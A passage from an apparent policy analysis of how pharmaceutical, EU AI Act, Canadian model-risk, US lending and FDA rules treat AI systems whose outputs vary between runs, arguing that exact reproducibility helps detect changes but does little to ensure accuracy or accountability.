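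Factories need these methods even for deterministic machines. A camera never takes exactly the same picture of a vial twice, because the light, the angle and the position of a floating particle all change. Determinism is therefore of little use to an inspector, since a program that always gives the same answer for the same picture can still accept a vial on one pass and reject it on the next.

The comparison also shows a danger of deterministic errors. Suppose ten vials each have a different kind of defect, and human inspectors reject each vial 85% of the time. A machine rejects nine of them on every pass and never rejects the tenth, so its average of 90% beats the inspectors'. If a production fault then gives 1,000 vials the tenth kind of defect, the inspectors would miss about 150 and the machine would miss all of them. A less consistent machine that rejected every kind of defect 90% of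 the time would miss about 100. The draft provides for separate pass marks for subgroups, which could catch this problem, but only if someone had made the tenth kind of defect a subgroup.

Models differ from inspectors in ways that weaken the analogy. Factories that use the same model share its mistakes, whereas inspectors have different eyes and habits and don't all get tired at once. Klimas accepts that AI failures can be more abrupt and more systemic than human ones, and suggests that factories might continue to exclude some uses, such as irreversible decisions to release a batch. Inspectors also look for a fairly limited range of defects, so a test set of vials may cover most of what they will meet. Reports about manufacturing problems can describe almost anything, so a test set of reports won't cover most of what a model will meet.

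Manufacturers would also have to repeat the comparison. They requalify inspectors periodically, and Klimas would have them do the same for models, with extra checks whenever a model's inputs or performance drift. This is difficult with a commercial model that the supplier can change without telling the customer.

Drapeau would test the model and its reviewer together. Factories already test a room and its staff together by rehearsing sterile production with a nutrient liquid in place of the medicine and checking whether microbes grow in it. For AI, a factory would plant known mistakes, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, and measure how many a given reviewer catches with a given version of the model on a given task. Changing the reviewer, model version or task would require a new assessment.

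An update can make a model more accurate and still let more errors past the reviewer. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, 4% of cases still end in an error. Suppose an update reduces the model's error rate to 8% but makes its mistakes more convincing, so the reviewer catches only 30% of them. The final error rate then rises to 5.6%.

### Logs and accuracy under the EU AI Act

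The EU AI Act imposes its main technical duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. After a postponement in 2026, the duties apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026).

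Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. For most systems, the Act doesn't list the settings that a log must contain. A triage service could therefore comply by recording its sampled answers, without making them repeatable. It might also comply with a log that omits the temperature and the seed, which would make an investigation much harder.

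The minimum storage period is also short. Suppliers and the organisations that use their systems must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident, so an organisation that deleted logs after six months would have had none left to examine. A triage service should probably keep its logs for at least as long as patients can bring a claim.

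Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance "in those respects" throughout the system's life. This wording concerns overall performance, so a sampling system can comply if its error rate stays steady, even when individual answers vary. The article also requires resilience to errors, faults and "inconsistencies" within the system. A regulator could count conflicting advice for the same patient as an inconsistency, and the supplier would then need to show how often this happens and why it is tolerable.

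Suppliers also have to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, which could make sampling settings a legal matter. A supplier that measured accuracy at temperature zero and then sold a system that samples randomly could mislead the hospitals that bought it.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or override its output. A nurse who sees a single answer, whether it was sampled or chosen greedily, gets no warning that the model was close to giving a different one. The nurse needs that warning during the call, while a full record helps an investigator afterwards.

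### Model-risk rules for banks and insurers

Financial supervisors have regulated models, most of them statistical, for much longer than medicines inspectors have. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions finalised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers federally regulated banks and insurers, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. Institutions must keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, have someone independent of the developers review them, and monitor them in use, with stricter controls for riskier models.

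Regulated industries mainly require repeatable validation. A reviewer should be able to repeat the developers' test and reach the same conclusion about the model, even if some answers differ. If developers report that a claims model is wrong on 3% of 2,000 cases, a second run that finds 3.4% broadly confirms their result, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. A run that finds 6% would need an explanation.

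A Canadian insurer could use sampled answers under E-23, but a full record of each answer wouldn't be enough. The insurer would also need evidence of the error rate, limits on where staff may use the model, and a plan for when performance gets worse. These duties also apply to models bought from suppliers, so the insurer can't blame the supplier for a lack of testing.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency relied from 2011 until April 2026 on guidance that asked banks for sound model development, independent validation, comparison of model results with actual outcomes, and documentation that an outsider could follow. The guidance did not require identical outputs from repeated runs, and many of the models it covered used random simulation. The shorter guidance with which bank supervisors replaced it keeps the same general approach but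 excludes generative AI.

No US model-risk guidance is written for banks that use language models for credit advice, and none forbids sampling. Skipping validation would still be unwise, because supervisors can object to unsafe practices and other laws apply to credit decisions.

Lending law may be harder to satisfy with randomly sampled advice. A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Suppose a model recommends refusal on 60% of runs and approval on the rest, and a loan officer follows whichever answer appears. The lender might cite the applicant's short credit history, but an identical applicant could have been approved on another run. The stated reason is true but incomplete, because it omits the random draw that decided the outcome. Storing the random seed would let the lender reproduce the refusal,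 but the stated reason would still be incomplete.

A bank has to ensure that chance doesn't decide who gets a loan. It could do this by using the model only to gather facts and applying a fixed rule to them. It could also sample several answers and send close cases to an officer who makes an independent decision and records the reasons. Neither design requires the model to use the same words every time.

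### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general rule that a medical device must give the same output every time it receives the same input. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, and for many other devices they must show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. In November 2024, the FDA met with outside advisers to discuss how to apply these standards to generative AI devices, including how to test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also covers a product's whole life, from data and design to performance in use.

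The manufacturer of a device that samples its answers would therefore have to test it with the settings that patients and doctors will use. A full record would help the manufacturer investigate complaints and report serious injuries, but it can't replace evidence of safety.

Some software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. A sampled recommendation could meet this condition if it showed the relevant facts about the patient and the guideline it applied, whereas a perfectly repeatable one with no explanation would fail. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, such as a symptom checker for the public.

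The FDA has taken a similar approach to AI in drug development and manufacturing. According to Drapeau, its draft guidance from January 2025 sets out seven steps for assessing whether a model is credible for a defined purpose. A model might be credible for summarising old inspection reports but not for deciding why a batch failed. The FDA would judge the evidence for the model's defined purpose, and repeatable outputs would be only one part of that evidence.

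### What identical outputs contribute

These rules have different aims, and exact reproducibility helps with some of them more than others:

| Rule | Main aim | What exact reproducibility would add |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | Safe medicines and reliable factory records | Easier proof that the factory still uses the system it tested |
| EU AI Act | Steady accuracy, and people who can notice and correct mistakes | A way to confirm a disputed log entry |
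| Canada's E-23 | Institutions that know and control the risks of their models | Simpler checks by independent reviewers |
| US lending law | Applicants who learn the real reasons for a refusal | The same result for identical applications |
| FDA device rules | Devices that are safe and effective in use | Easier investigation of complaints |

Repeatability is most useful for detecting changes. The draft annex requires factories to guard against unauthorised changes to a tested model. A factory that can reproduce the model's outputs, through greedy decoding or stored seeds, can rerun a set of stored cases every morning and investigate if any output differs. A match shows only that the outputs for those cases haven't changed, so the factory would still need to control access to the model and its software.

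Identical outputs do much less to ensure accuracy. The drafters evidently know this, because most of the annex covers test data, pass marks and monitoring, which would all remain if they dropped the determinism requirement. But that requirement can exclude the safer of two systems. Suppose the old process missed 3% of serious defects. One model always gives the same answer and also misses 3%, while another varies between runs but misses 1% overall and no more than 2% in any subgroup. The draft would accept the first model and bar the second.

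That might still be the right decision for some critical uses, because a factory that can't stop its supplier from changing a model can't be sure the error rate will stay at 1%. If the drafters are worried about this, they could directly require the factory to control the model's version. A hosted language model would then fail because the factory can't freeze it, and a frozen model on the factory's own machines would still need an acceptable error rate.

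Identical outputs also don't establish who is responsible. According to Drapeau, the FDA sent a warning letter in April 2026 to a drug manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The manufacturer would have broken the rule even if the AI had produced the same documents every time, because nobody with the authority to approve them had properly checked them.
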